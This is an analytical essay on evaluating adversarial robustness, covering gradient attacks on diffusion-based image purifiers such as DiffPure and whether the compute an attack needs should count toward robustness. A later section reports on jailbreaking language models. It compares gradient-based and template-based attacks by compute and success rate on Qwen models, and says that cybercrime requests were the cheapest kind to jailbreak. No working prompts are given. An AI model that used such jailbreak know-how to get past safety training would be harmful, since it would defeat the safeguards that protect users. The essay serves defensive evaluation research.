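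The ImageNet results are inconclusive. With perturbations limited to 4/255, Du and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 22% for one classifier protected by DiffPure and 34% for another. Nie and colleagues had reported 41% and 44% for the same classifiers, and Kang and colleagues had reported 28% and 31% using DiffAttack. DiffAttack therefore gave the lower figure for the second classifier, but Du and colleagues tested only 100 images, too few to distinguish 31% from 34%.

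DiffAttack is probably weaker than its published results suggest, but 61.57% is not directly comparable with 46.88%, and it comes from a paper proposing a competing attack. An independent group could resolve the dispute by saving the images from both attacks and retesting them by the same rule. The case against the original 71% doesn't depend on the outcome, because Li and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and Du and colleagues all measured much lower figures without using DiffAttack.

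### A defense that lost almost everything

Measured robustness fell more for the energy-based defense of Hill and colleagues, although the drop was measured on a model other than the original. Hill and colleagues had reported 54.90% robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT, but nobody had attacked their purifier with gradients through the whole chain. Du and colleagues did so, which took about 13 minutes per image, or four and a half days for their sample of 510.

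Du and colleagues compare their 6.08% robust accuracy with Hill and colleagues' 54.90%, but they measured 6.08% on a version of the model they had retrained with smooth activations, while 54.90% is for the original model. The proper comparison is between attacks on the smooth model, where accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the exact gradient. When they repeated the BPDA attack on the original model, they measured 53.50%, close to the published figure.

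The two models behave alike in other respects. Averaged over 50 runs, the smooth version labels 84.51% of unattacked images correctly, and the original 81.12%. BPDA gives similar results on both. The original probably also has adversarial examples for most images that its gradient doesn't lead to. Smoothing the activations was intended only to make the gradient useful, so it is unlikely to have turned a truly robust model into an almost defenseless one.

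An attacker could test for gradient masking by crafting images against the smooth copy and submitting them to the original. If many of them fooled the original, its apparent robustness would be due to gradient masking, and no amount of computation spent on its own exact gradient would have exposed the weakness. The amount of computation backpropagation required had hidden the smooth model's weakness, but exposing the original's would also take a different kind of attack.

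### What the surviving 40% means

Before anyone attacked them with exact gradients, DiffPure and the 1,500-step energy-based purifier both seemed reasonably robust, and both seemed to require a lot of compute to test. Under those attacks, DiffPure kept about 42% robust accuracy. The smooth version of the energy-based purifier kept about 6% despite its much longer chain, so chain length did not indicate how robust the defenses were.

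Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing the number of cleaning steps in DiffPure itself. They used DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model that adds no fresh noise between steps and still works when the steps are few and large. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 cleaning steps and 41.41% with one. Attacking the 100-step version takes a hundred times as many calls to the diffusion network, but that version was not measurably more robust against an attacker who made them all.

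With the standard sampler, using fewer steps reduced robust accuracy, to 31.25% at five steps. But accuracy on unattacked images also fell, from 90.49% to 68.75%, so the shortened purifier was damaging the images. The drop in robust accuracy therefore doesn't show that the extra steps had been resisting the attack.

Adding more noise before cleaning did improve robustness. Li and colleagues kept the number of DDIM cleaning steps at five and increased the noise from 100 to 150 steps on the diffusion model's scale. The extra noise requires no more network calls, so the attack takes the same amount of compute. Robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. This result matches the trade-off that Nie and colleagues' theorems suggest, and is good evidence that DiffPure's noise provides some protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's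 compute budget.

DiffPure also passes two of the checks that Athalye and colleagues propose for masked gradients. If a defense's gradients are misleading, attacks that don't use them often do better than attacks that do. Kang and colleagues tried two such attacks on DiffPure, and both left robust accuracy at about 83%, far higher than the gradient-based attacks did. A larger perturbation budget should also help the attacker, and in Kang and colleagues' tests, doubling it from 4/255 to 8/255 reduced robust accuracy from 71.88% to 46.88%. Athalye and colleagues warn that a defense can pass their checks and still have masked gradients.

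DiffPure was attractive because, at 71%, it appeared to beat the best defenses without diffusion, which Kang and colleagues put at about 65% in the same setting. At 42%, it is far behind them, though still well above an undefended classifier's zero. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% for the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which has no purifier and no long chain to backpropagate through.

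We still don't know whether the true figure for DiffPure is close to 42%. The strongest attacks so far use similar methods, following an averaged gradient of a standard loss, usually for 100 or 200 steps. Li and colleagues' test with twice the steps and samples suggests that this kind of attack wouldn't lower the figure much further, but it doesn't rule out a better kind. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, needed much more than extra PGD steps to break the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense.

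Robust accuracy was the same with a single cleaning step, which leaves far less room than a long chain for an exact gradient to weaken before it reaches the image. Lost gradients are therefore a less likely explanation for the surviving images. A better attack, if one exists, will probably have to overcome the noise or the limits of following gradients at all, not just backpropagate faster. The 42% figure may not be the lowest anyone has reached. Du and colleagues claim the strongest attack to date, but they compare it only with BPDA, the adjoint method, the surrogate and DiffAttack. They cite *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), another study of attacks on diffusion purifiers, but don't test their attack against it.

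## Why do evaluation standards refuse to credit the cost of an attack?

The field's evaluation guidelines don't count the time an attack takes as robustness. Under them, someone defending DiffPure can't offset its accuracy of only about 42% under attack by pointing out that each attack took about 18 minutes, far longer than an attack on an ordinary classifier. Athalye and colleagues set out the rule in 2018 that it is not meaningful to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand iterations. They imagine two equally robust defenses, where generating an adversarial example takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other. In their view, the extra nine seconds add no robustness.

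In 2019, Carlini and colleagues told evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as necessary to develop the best attack. They were a little more cautious about ruling out limits on the time it takes to run one. Carlini had written in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) that "no reasonable threat model" lets an attacker compute 10 or 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. He and his colleagues changed "no" to "few" in the 2019 guidelines, which replaced that page.

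Researchers still give defenses no credit for the computation an attack requires. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines defenses that alter a language model's outputs to stop other people from training a good copy on them. Its framework limits the attacker's queries to the model, to 5,231 in one experiment, but does not limit computation on the collected outputs. Simply deleting repetitions from those outputs restored much of the usefulness that one defense had appeared to remove.

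Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2019 guidelines spell out a full argument for ignoring cost. The reasons scattered through them and through later work fit together like this:

1. Robustness depends on the worst input that the threat model allows, however hard that input is to find.
2. A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness.
3. The cost of the best known attack is not a lower bound on the cost of all attacks.
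4. Better hardware and algorithms make any fixed amount of computation cheaper over time.

If robustness is defined by the worst input, the computation needed to find that input is irrelevant, and the definition alone is enough reason to refuse credit. The remaining claims are reasons to distrust estimates of how much computation an attack needs, so they would still allow some credit for a defense with a trustworthy estimate.

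### The worst case

Carlini and colleagues give this formula as a common way to define robustness:

average over (x, y) of [ the largest L( f(x′), y ) for any x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss. D measures how far the altered image x′ is from the original. For each image, the formula takes the most damaging alteration within the perturbation budget. The paper also gives a second definition, the average size of the smallest alteration that causes an error. Neither definition depends on how long it takes to find the alteration.

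Ignoring how much computation an attack needs has two advantages. A claim about the worst case is falsifiable, because a single verified adversarial example refutes it for that image, whatever hardware the attacker used. Inventing a better attack also changes only the estimate of worst-case robustness, not its true value.

But the formula isn't a reason to ignore the compute an attack needs, because the two sides disagree about which formula to use. Someone who thinks compute matters would look for the worst input that an attacker can find within a fixed compute limit. The example of one second against ten has the same problem. It starts from the assumption that the two defenses are equally robust and concludes that the one that takes longer to attack is no more robust. Anyone who counts search time as part of robustness would reject that assumption.

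Computer security offers a precedent for including a compute budget in the definition of robustness. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that formal definitions of security typically cover all attackers who satisfy some computational assumption, such as a limit on how fast their running time may grow. A definition with a budget is therefore a respectable alternative, and the worst-case formula needs a justification other than custom.

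Carlini and colleagues write that meaningful defenses require "reasonable constraints" on the attacker. Without them, an attacker could flip bits in the network's weights or alter an image so heavily that its meaning changed. They concede that the usual limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly. A critic may ask why evaluators who accept one artificial limit should not also accept a limit on computation.

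Evaluation standards have a fairly good reason to set a perturbation budget but not a compute budget. Without a perturbation budget, a changed answer might not be an error at all, whereas whether the classifier was fooled can be judged without a compute budget. This reason doesn't explain the ban on tampering with the weights, though. That ban limits what the attacker can do, and evaluators accept it because defending the weights is somebody else's job. The 2019 guidelines therefore already restrict the attacker's capabilities, as a compute budget would, and whether to add such a budget depends on whether it would be reasonable for the attacker in question.

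### Failed attacks

Evaluators can't simply calculate the worst case. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy under the usual pixel limits is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method is efficient in every case. This hardness doesn't protect a defender, because finding an adversarial example for an ordinary network is usually easy, even though proving that none exists can be very hard. Evaluators therefore have to rely on attacks, and Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which a defender has to show that no attack can work but an attacker needs only one that does.

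*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how loose the upper bound can be. Its attacks reduced the accuracy of thirteen defenses, all published at three leading machine learning conferences, to substantially below what had been claimed. Almost all the developers had taken the care to test their own work with adaptive attacks, whereas hardly any defenses had faced such attacks in 2017 and about a third had in 2018. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers, all but one group acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the remaining group didn't reply to the initial message.

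This part of the argument is sound, but it isn't a reason to ignore the compute budget. Suppose a developer claims 70% robust accuracy against attackers with one hour on one graphics card, and the best known one-hour attack leaves 70%. That figure is still an upper bound, because a better attack might achieve more in the same hour. Claims about attackers with unlimited compute are equally vulnerable to attacks that nobody has tried. But an evaluator must not run an attack within their own compute budget and report the result as if it came from an attacker with a larger one. DiffPure's original 71% misled people in roughly this way.

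A mathematical proof avoids the problem because it gives a lower bound on robustness that holds however much computation the attacker uses. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where both are possible, but they add that the best unproven defenses often appear far more robust than the best proven ones, and that a proof usually covers only the images tested. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds out of their ranking because these are often well below the true robustness. Most defenses can therefore be tested only by attacking them, and the computation an attack takes shows only how hard that attack is to run.

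### Undiscovered attacks

Even if the best known attack needs 8,000 runs of a defense, one that needs less computation may still exist. PixelDefend's developers thought that differentiating through their whole defense would take too much computation, but an attack using BPDA broke it without doing so. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern two years later, which suggests that the field's inexperience was not the only cause. Their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenses' developers had tried. In each case they stayed as close as they could to plain gradient descent with a well-chosen loss, and they used only well-known techniques.

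They also explain why a complicated defense may not need a complicated attack. Often only one or two of its parts matter for security, and an attacker who defeats those can ignore the rest. When the gradient is hard to compute, a method that doesn't use gradients sometimes does better. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that an image that fools a randomized defense under a moderate number of random settings will often fool it under the rest, however many there are. In all of these cases, the computation required by the defense, or by the obvious attack on it, is a poor guide to how much an attacker needs.

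Nasr and colleagues describe existing automated attacks on language models as slow and expensive, yet skilled people routinely outperform those attacks by creative trial and error. A defender who measured security by the computation an automated attack used would overlook these more effective human attacks.

Still, cryptography also has a gap between the best known attack and the best possible one. No one has proved that breaking a modern cipher takes as much work as its designers claim. People trust the ciphers because many capable researchers have looked for shortcuts for a long time and published what they found. The argument from undiscovered attacks therefore depends on how hard people have looked, and they have usually not looked very hard for attacks on defenses against adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only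 one paper set out to re-evaluate earlier defenses. DiffPure has received more attention than most defenses, and so far attackers have kept finding better methods against it.

### The cost of developing an attack and the cost of running it

Carlini and colleagues describe the "infinitely thorough" adversary as someone who spends unlimited time developing an attack, rather than someone with unlimited computing power. Developing an attack takes skilled people. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as they did evaluating them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own analysis and tuning. AI systems that write and run research code have appeared since then, and if they can take over some of this work, development will be an even weaker barrier.

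It is easy to justify ignoring the effort of developing an attack, because once one person has written the code, anyone can download it. A defender can only hope that nobody writes it. But running the attack takes computation for every image, even with published code. An evaluator can therefore assume an infinitely thorough adversary and still ask how much computation the finished attack needs.

The guidelines' argument about the compute needed to run an attack relies on the claim that few realistic attackers could manage 100 iterations but not 1,000. The claim holds up even for DiffPure, an unusually slow target. Running 1,000 PGD steps against it would take about three hours per image, compared with 18 minutes for 100 steps, and someone who badly wants one photograph misclassified can wait three hours.

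The argument against crediting computational cost doesn't extend to every number of iterations. Carlini and colleagues mention cases in which a white-box attack needed a million. At about 11 seconds per step, a million steps against DiffPure would take one graphics card about 125 days per image, and many realistic attackers would give up long before that. The 2018 example compared one second with ten, a difference nobody would care about, so it gives little guidance when the difference is between minutes and months.

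### Falling prices

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, is the standard example of an attack cost that didn't last. A DES key has 56 bits, so an attacker has to search up to 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 72 quadrillion. That number stayed the same, but searching the keys became cheaper. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. By 2006, researchers at the universities of Bochum and Kiel had built one from off-the-shelf chips for about $10,000 that took roughly a week on average.

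Computation on graphics cards has also become cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years across 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, cheaper hardware would offset a tenfold increase in computation, such as from one second to ten, in a little over eight years. Prices may have moved differently since 2021.

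New algorithms can lower the cost of an attack much faster than better hardware can. The surrogate attack on DiffPure appeared a year after the adjoint attack, takes about 4 minutes per image instead of 23, and is far stronger. Hardware improvements alone would take about six years to produce the same saving at Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's rate, and they wouldn't make the attack stronger.

As computation gets cheaper, an attack that needs a fixed amount of it becomes easier to afford. But defenders buy the same hardware, so they can run a longer purifier for the same money, which also makes each attack longer. Whether this keeps defenders ahead depends on how quickly the attacker's costs rise with the defender's.

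Encryption also has to last longer than most classifications. An eavesdropper who recorded a DES message in 1980 could store it and read it in 1998. A spammer has to fool the filter that is running today, and an adversarial example that becomes feasible to compute in ten years is useless if the operator has replaced the filter by then. For a system in use, the computation an attack requires therefore matters only during the system's working life. A robustness figure in a paper is more like the stored message, since readers may rely on it for years. A paper that counts the computation required for an attack as robustness would at least have to date the claim.

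### Kerckhoffs' principle and the attacker's resources

Researchers sometimes cite Kerckhoffs' principle as a reason to assume powerful attackers. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, defines it as the requirement that a cryptosystem's security depend only on the choice of its keys, with everything else considered public knowledge. This definition covers what the attacker knows, but doesn't specify how much the attacker can compute.

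Auguste Kerckhoffs' principle would make little sense if an attacker's effort never counted. When a cipher's design is public and only the key is secret, an attacker can usually try every key. The cipher protects its users because trying them all takes too long. In his original 1883 article, Kerckhoffs called for a cipher that is practically, if not mathematically, indecipherable. He thought battlefield messages mattered for only a few hours, so an enemy who needed a week to read one would usually be too late.

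A purifier, however, has no equivalent of a key. Once its design and weights are public, the attacker lacks only its fresh random numbers, and EOT makes those much less of an obstacle. Kerckhoffs' principle therefore rules out hiding the purifier from the attacker, but whether the remaining computation is enough to protect it is a separate question.

Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle for assuming an attacker who knows the system and has sufficient computing power, though the principle supports only the assumption about knowledge. Their better reason is that they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. They tested twelve defenses for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against the majority. Given these results, they would have had trouble learning much from attackers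 with little computing power.

They accept that many real systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They distinguish such systems from a defense that can be broken with a few days of GPU time, and they would give no credit for computational hardness to one that a GPU cluster could overcome in 24 hours. DiffPure is far easier to attack than that, since an attack takes 18 minutes per image and a single GPU can therefore attack 80 images in a day.

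This position is more moderate than the 2018 rule and probably better, because it explains why ten seconds of computation shouldn't count as robustness but the computation needed to break a cipher should. Nasr and colleagues don't say how an evaluator should treat a defense between those extremes. For example, an attack that occupied a large cluster for a year would take far less computation than breaking a modern cipher, but almost no one except governments and the largest companies could run it.

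### Three motives for studying defenses

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for evaluating robustness, and the case for ignoring cost is not equally good for all of them.

Security is the most obvious of the three purposes for evaluating a defense. Someone may want to get malware past a detector or an advertisement past an ad-blocker, but will try only if the gain exceeds the effort. In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask that a threat model for this purpose realistically describe some adversary. They add that the literature's favorite example, fooling a self-driving car, may have limited relevance because few people would profit from it. If a realistic description includes the attacker's incentives, it should presumably include the attacker's budget too. Carlini and colleagues nonetheless argue that an infinitely thorough adversary suits all three purposes, because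 each requires some sense of a defense's maximum vulnerability. For security, that assumption is cautious, and sensible when the defender knows little about who will attack, but a defender could reasonably make a different one.

A second motive is to test how a system copes with rare conditions when no one is attacking it. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas a deliberate search for bad inputs might find it quickly. The tester uses the attack to locate failures, and only the tester has to do the search. Rain, glare or a damaged road sign can produce a bad input without any search. Making a purifier's gradient slower to compute would lengthen the test without removing any failures, so the 2018 rule is right here without qualification.

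Researchers also compare machines with people. A classifier may beat humans on ordinary photographs and still make mistakes on altered ones that no human would make, which suggests that it decides differently. The amount of computation needed to find those mistakes doesn't affect whether that difference exists. It does complicate the comparison a little, because researchers can't backpropagate through a person and have to use weaker attacks on people. Even so, Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that some adversarial examples fool humans who have only a short time to look. The measured gap may therefore partly reflect how thoroughly researchers can attack each of them.

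### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy, and its rules bar most purification defenses. An eligible classifier must have gradients that are not generally zero, always return the same output for the same image, and not run an optimization loop (a search for an answer by repeated improvement) while classifying.

Croce and colleagues adopted these rules because defenses that break them often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust. Zero gradients force an attacker to use substitutes such as BPDA, which are difficult to standardize. Randomness makes robust accuracy less clearly defined and gradients noisy, and EOT doesn't always fix the noise. Optimization loops can make backpropagation very difficult or, in their words, "extremely expensive".

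A defense thus earns no points on RobustBench for taking a lot of computation to attack, and may be kept off the list altogether for that reason. The relevant budget is the evaluator's, since Croce and colleagues aim to measure robustness as accurately as possible with a reasonable amount of computation, and their paper reports evaluations of more than 120 models. They would replace AutoAttack only with another standard attack that did consistently better with a similar amount of computation. They admit that the rules may bias the ranking and promise to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses. On the project's web page, they also recognize that defenses with concrete provable guarantees do improve robustness, even though they fall outside the rules.

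DiffPure draws fresh noise on every run, so it is ineligible whether or not its cleaning steps count as an optimization loop. Excluding it prevented a large error in the ranking. The project's web page lists 75 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at 8/255, with robust accuracies from 41.44% to 73.71%. DiffPure's original score of about 71% would place it in the top six, while its score of about 42% under exact-gradient attacks would place it next to last. The same rule would also exclude a randomized purifier that was robust, unless its developers could prove its robustness.

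## When does an attacker's limited budget belong in the threat model?

A ranking of classifiers can reasonably leave out the attacker's costs, but someone running a spam filter wants to know how much spam will get through from real spammers. Those spammers have limited money and equipment, and they give up when an attack costs more than it earns. If a purifier made every attack unprofitable, the filter would keep spammers out even though adversarial examples still existed.

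People in computer security accepted this reasoning long before anyone studied adversarial examples, and it justifies including some budgets in a threat model. An operator can rely on a limit it enforces, such as a cap on queries. If the operator is only guessing what hardware the attacker owns, a robustness claim holds only if the guess is right, and whoever makes the claim should say so.

### The work factor

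In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed principles for designing secure computers. One of them, borrowed from physical security, is to compare the cost of getting around a protection, called the work factor, with the resources of a likely attacker. Manufacturers similarly sell safes with a rating for how many minutes the door withstands an expert with power tools.

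Saltzer and Schroeder use the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. If an attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, and each guess takes, say, five seconds, trying them all takes 26 days, and four letters may be enough. A computer that tests a million guesses per second can try them all in less than half a second.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" says that the work factor principle, which compares the effort needed to break a protection with the attacker's resources, applies only imperfectly to computers. An attacker often can't defeat a protection by systematic search and instead waits for a hardware fault or looks for a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Purifiers have the same problem, since an attacker may find a shortcut at any time.

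In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) reports that most analysts and developers now embrace the work factor, partly because they have more experience with other kinds of weakness. He adds that work factors for different weaknesses are often hard to compare. For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error but take very different kinds of effort.

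### The economic argument

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked researchers to study plausible attackers. They complained that most papers on defenses assumed an attacker who makes tiny changes to a randomly chosen image, and they couldn't find a real system where an attacker would have to work that way. They also wanted researchers to consider how easy an attack is compared with what it achieves.

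The economic argument fits in one line. If a success is worth V to the attacker, and an attack costs c and succeeds with probability p, the attacker can expect to make

profit = p · V − c

An attacker motivated by money stays away if every available attack has a negative expected profit. The defender can make it negative by lowering the attack's chance of success, which robust accuracy measures, or by raising its cost. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that making attacks expensive could work as well as making them fail more often.

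Suppose a spammer earns 10 cents for each altered image that gets past a filter and rents a graphics card for 50 cents an hour. If the filter uses DiffPure and the attack takes 18 minutes per image, each attempt costs 15 cents. The spammer loses money even if the attack always works, so a filter with no worst-case robustness would be enough to stop them.

Companies already rely on this kind of protection. Gilmer and colleagues note that malware detectors are often deployed on the assumption that a motivated attacker could fool them, in settings where attackers have little incentive to try. A detector that makes mistakes can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for a malware author to change. They also praise a spam detector that still made errors in the worst case but was designed to handle deliberate misspellings, which spammers were using at the time. More recently, *Adversarial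 Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) added computational effort to its definition of an attacker's capability, alongside knowledge and limits on the perturbation.

I think the reasoning is sound, but the condition about every available attack is hard to meet. In the spam example, the surrogate attack takes about 4 minutes per image instead of 18 and fools DiffPure about half the time. Each attempt costs a little over 3 cents and earns 5 cents on average, so only the weaker attack is profitable.

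Some attackers can ignore the perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream a boxing match and have to evade software that recognizes the broadcast. At 18 minutes per frame and 30 frames per second, an exact-gradient attack would take nine hours for each second of video, so nobody could do it live. But real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the worse picture. Someone who wants to confuse a self-driving car can knock over the stop sign, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

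An attacker who doesn't care which image the classifier gets wrong can submit unaltered images until one is mislabeled, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. DiffPure mislabels about 11% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so this takes about nine tries on average, compared with about 8,000 runs for the exact-gradient attack. Against an undefended classifier with 95% accuracy, it takes about 20 tries, so adding DiffPure makes the system easier for this attacker to attack. The method doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular image mislabeled, so any statement of a work factor has to specify the attacker's goal.

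### Robust accuracy with two budgets

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, put computing time into the attacker's budget with a formula:

budget used = size of the change + θ · time taken

The parameter θ sets how much the attacker cares about time. At θ = 0 the formula reduces to the usual perturbation budget, and at θ = 2 the attacker weights time twice as heavily as distortion. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that attackers with unlimited computation are unrealistic, since an attack that takes days is little use against a system that works in real time.

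"The Space of Adversarial Strategies" took known attacks apart and recombined the pieces into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. It recorded the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each budget and joined these points into a curve. No single attack was best at every budget. Counting the time an attack took didn't always change which attacks looked good. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it made almost no difference to the ranking when the limit applied to each pixel value separately, as 8/255 does, but a large difference when the limit was on the number of pixels changed. The rankings on CIFAR-10 didn't match those on any other dataset, so the MNIST result may not carry over to the images that DiffPure's evaluators used.

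Adding time to distortion has a drawback. An attacker who works quickly can spend the savings on a larger change, so an image far outside the 8/255 limit might still count as within budget. Distortion and seconds also have different units, and there is no natural value for θ. Two separate limits avoid both problems. With ε for the perturbation budget and C for the compute budget per image, robust accuracy becomes

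R(ε, C) = the lowest accuracy that any one attack procedure can cause while changing each image by at most ε and spending at most C on it

The definition has to specify "any one attack procedure" because, for every image that has an adversarial example, there is a trivial program that just prints that example. If the definition allowed a different program for each image, the attacker's computation would always be close to zero, and R would equal the worst case whatever the value of C. A single procedure has to work on new images. Evaluators also need to report any computation the attacker does in advance, because otherwise the attacker could do most of it then and leave it uncounted.

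R never rises as either budget grows. It equals ordinary accuracy when ε is zero, and it approaches the worst-case figure specified in the evaluation standards as C grows without limit. The disagreement over cost is therefore about whether R is also worth reporting at finite values of C.

Two defenses with invented numbers show why it might be. Both face a limit of 8/255, and the time is for one graphics card:

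| Computation per image | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 88% | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 49% |
| 100 minutes | 55% | 45% |
| 1,000 minutes | 12% | 45% |
| 10,000 minutes | 0% | 45% |

Defense A only delays failure and eventually falls to 0%, while Defense B levels off at 45%, so B ranks higher in a worst-case evaluation. An operator whose attackers all give up after ten minutes should prefer A, which is 31 points better at that time. An evaluator who stops at 100 minutes will also prefer A, without knowing that it would collapse soon afterward.

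Each row allows ten times as much computation as the one above. Falling hardware prices would slowly move an attacker with a fixed amount of money down the table, and a better algorithm could move them several rows at once. Either change would make Defense A ineffective. Defense B would lose no more robustness if its curve is flat, though no set of attacks can prove that it is.

So far DiffPure looks more like Defense B. Extra PGD steps or EOT samples barely lowered its robust accuracy, and the surrogate attack causes most of the drop in accuracy in 4 minutes per image. Counting the compute an attack needs would therefore make DiffPure more robust only against attackers who can't spend a few minutes per image. The smooth version of the energy-based purifier is closer to Defense A, because it held up under BPDA but collapsed under the exact gradient.

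### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues draw curves of this kind for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers usually report the share of requests that succeed within a fixed number of queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that a model that complies on the first query and a model that complies only on the tenth both score 100% after ten queries.

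They measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's individual arithmetic operations. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (pieces of words) takes about 2 · N · L FLOPs, so a 250-token answer from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion FLOPs, or 3.5 TFLOPs. Unlike running time, this count doesn't depend on the attacker's graphics card.

The study tests three families of attack (gradient-based, iterative-refinement and template-based) on ten models. The main test set is HarmBench, which has 200 harmful requests. For each request, the attack proposes a prompt, the target model answers, and another language model judges whether the answer is harmful. This repeats until the attack succeeds or has used ten queries. The main measure is compute to 50% risk, the average computation per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

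For Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, the results were:

| Parameters | Gradient, compute to 50% risk | Template, compute to 50% risk | Gradient, success after ten queries | Template, success after ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 TFLOPs | 8.2 TFLOPs | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 TFLOPs | 13.4 TFLOPs | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 TFLOPs | 22.8 TFLOPs | 73% | 94% |

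The gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who wants to save money will use templates on the largest model, which takes 22.8 TFLOPs instead of 399.7. A developer who advertised the 20-fold increase would be describing an attack that this attacker has no reason to run. The compute needed to break a system is the amount required by the least demanding attack that works. Smith mentions two principles from a security textbook that reflect this idea, "easiest penetration" and "weakest link".

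The two ratios are less informative than they look. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest and uses about 15 times as much computation per query, so most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a bigger model, which also requires more computation from the operator. The template figures also include the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target. An answer from the smallest model takes only about 0.25 TFLOPs, so the judge must account for nearly all of the 8.2. If attackers read the answers themselves, they don't need to run a judge, and the computation needed for templates would also rise roughly in line with the size of the model.

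The success rates don't have this problem, and they support Ehghaghi and colleagues' view that larger models resist the gradient attack better but gain little against templates. Leaving out the judge would widen the gap between the two attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model, so templates would still take less compute.

Considering only the attack that needs the least compute changes the verdict on some other results too. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. Templates needed the least compute on both models, and the compute they required rose from 21.2 TFLOPs on the original to 24.5 on the safety-trained version. An attacker trying to minimize compute therefore faces a slightly harder target, even though the gradient attack succeeded on 67% of requests to the safety-trained version, compared with 36% for the original. The TFLOP figures are averages over all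 requests, so they can mislead about an attacker who wants a particular kind of help. Within the safety-trained model, compute to 50% risk varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with cybercrime at the low end and harassment at the high end.

Ehghaghi and colleagues stop at ten queries and record an attack's cost as infinite if it hasn't reached 50% by then, although an eleventh query might have been enough. The curves end too early to show whether a model levels off or only delays failure. A provider could hold someone using templates on a hosted model to ten queries. But the gradient attack requires the model's weights, and someone who has them can run as many steps as they like. The exact-gradient attacks on DiffPure ran for 100 or 200 steps.

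Ehghaghi and colleagues also didn't test adaptive attacks, which they expect would lower the measured robustness. None of the attacks they measured took enough computation to deter anyone. Running the gradient attack for ten steps on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. Their method could still show that some other model takes too much computation to attack.

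### Enforced and assumed budgets

A four-letter password may be adequate at a terminal because every guess has to go through a system that controls how fast guesses are checked. An attacker who can test guesses on their own computer escapes that control, even though the number of possible passwords is the same.

A defender enforces a budget when its own system stops the attacker from exceeding it, for example through query limits, delays between queries, or account bans. The budget is only an assumption if it depends on something the defender can't control, such as how many graphics cards the attacker owns or how long they are willing to wait.

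Under the white-box threat model, any limit on the attacker's computation is an assumption. An attacker with a copy of DiffPure can run it 8,000 times on their own computer and submit one finished image to the real system, so the operator sees a single ordinary query. If the weights are secret and the attacker has no good substitute model, they have to learn about the defense by sending it images, which the operator can count. Gilmer and colleagues list a cap on queries among the rules a threat model may include.

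An enforced limit on an attacker's budget can still be too loose to protect a classifier. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under the usual pixel limit. They drew a line across each digit at a random position and angle, without using the classifier's weights, design or training data. The median number of queries before the classifier made a mistake was six, so an enforced cap of a hundred queries would have been nearly useless.

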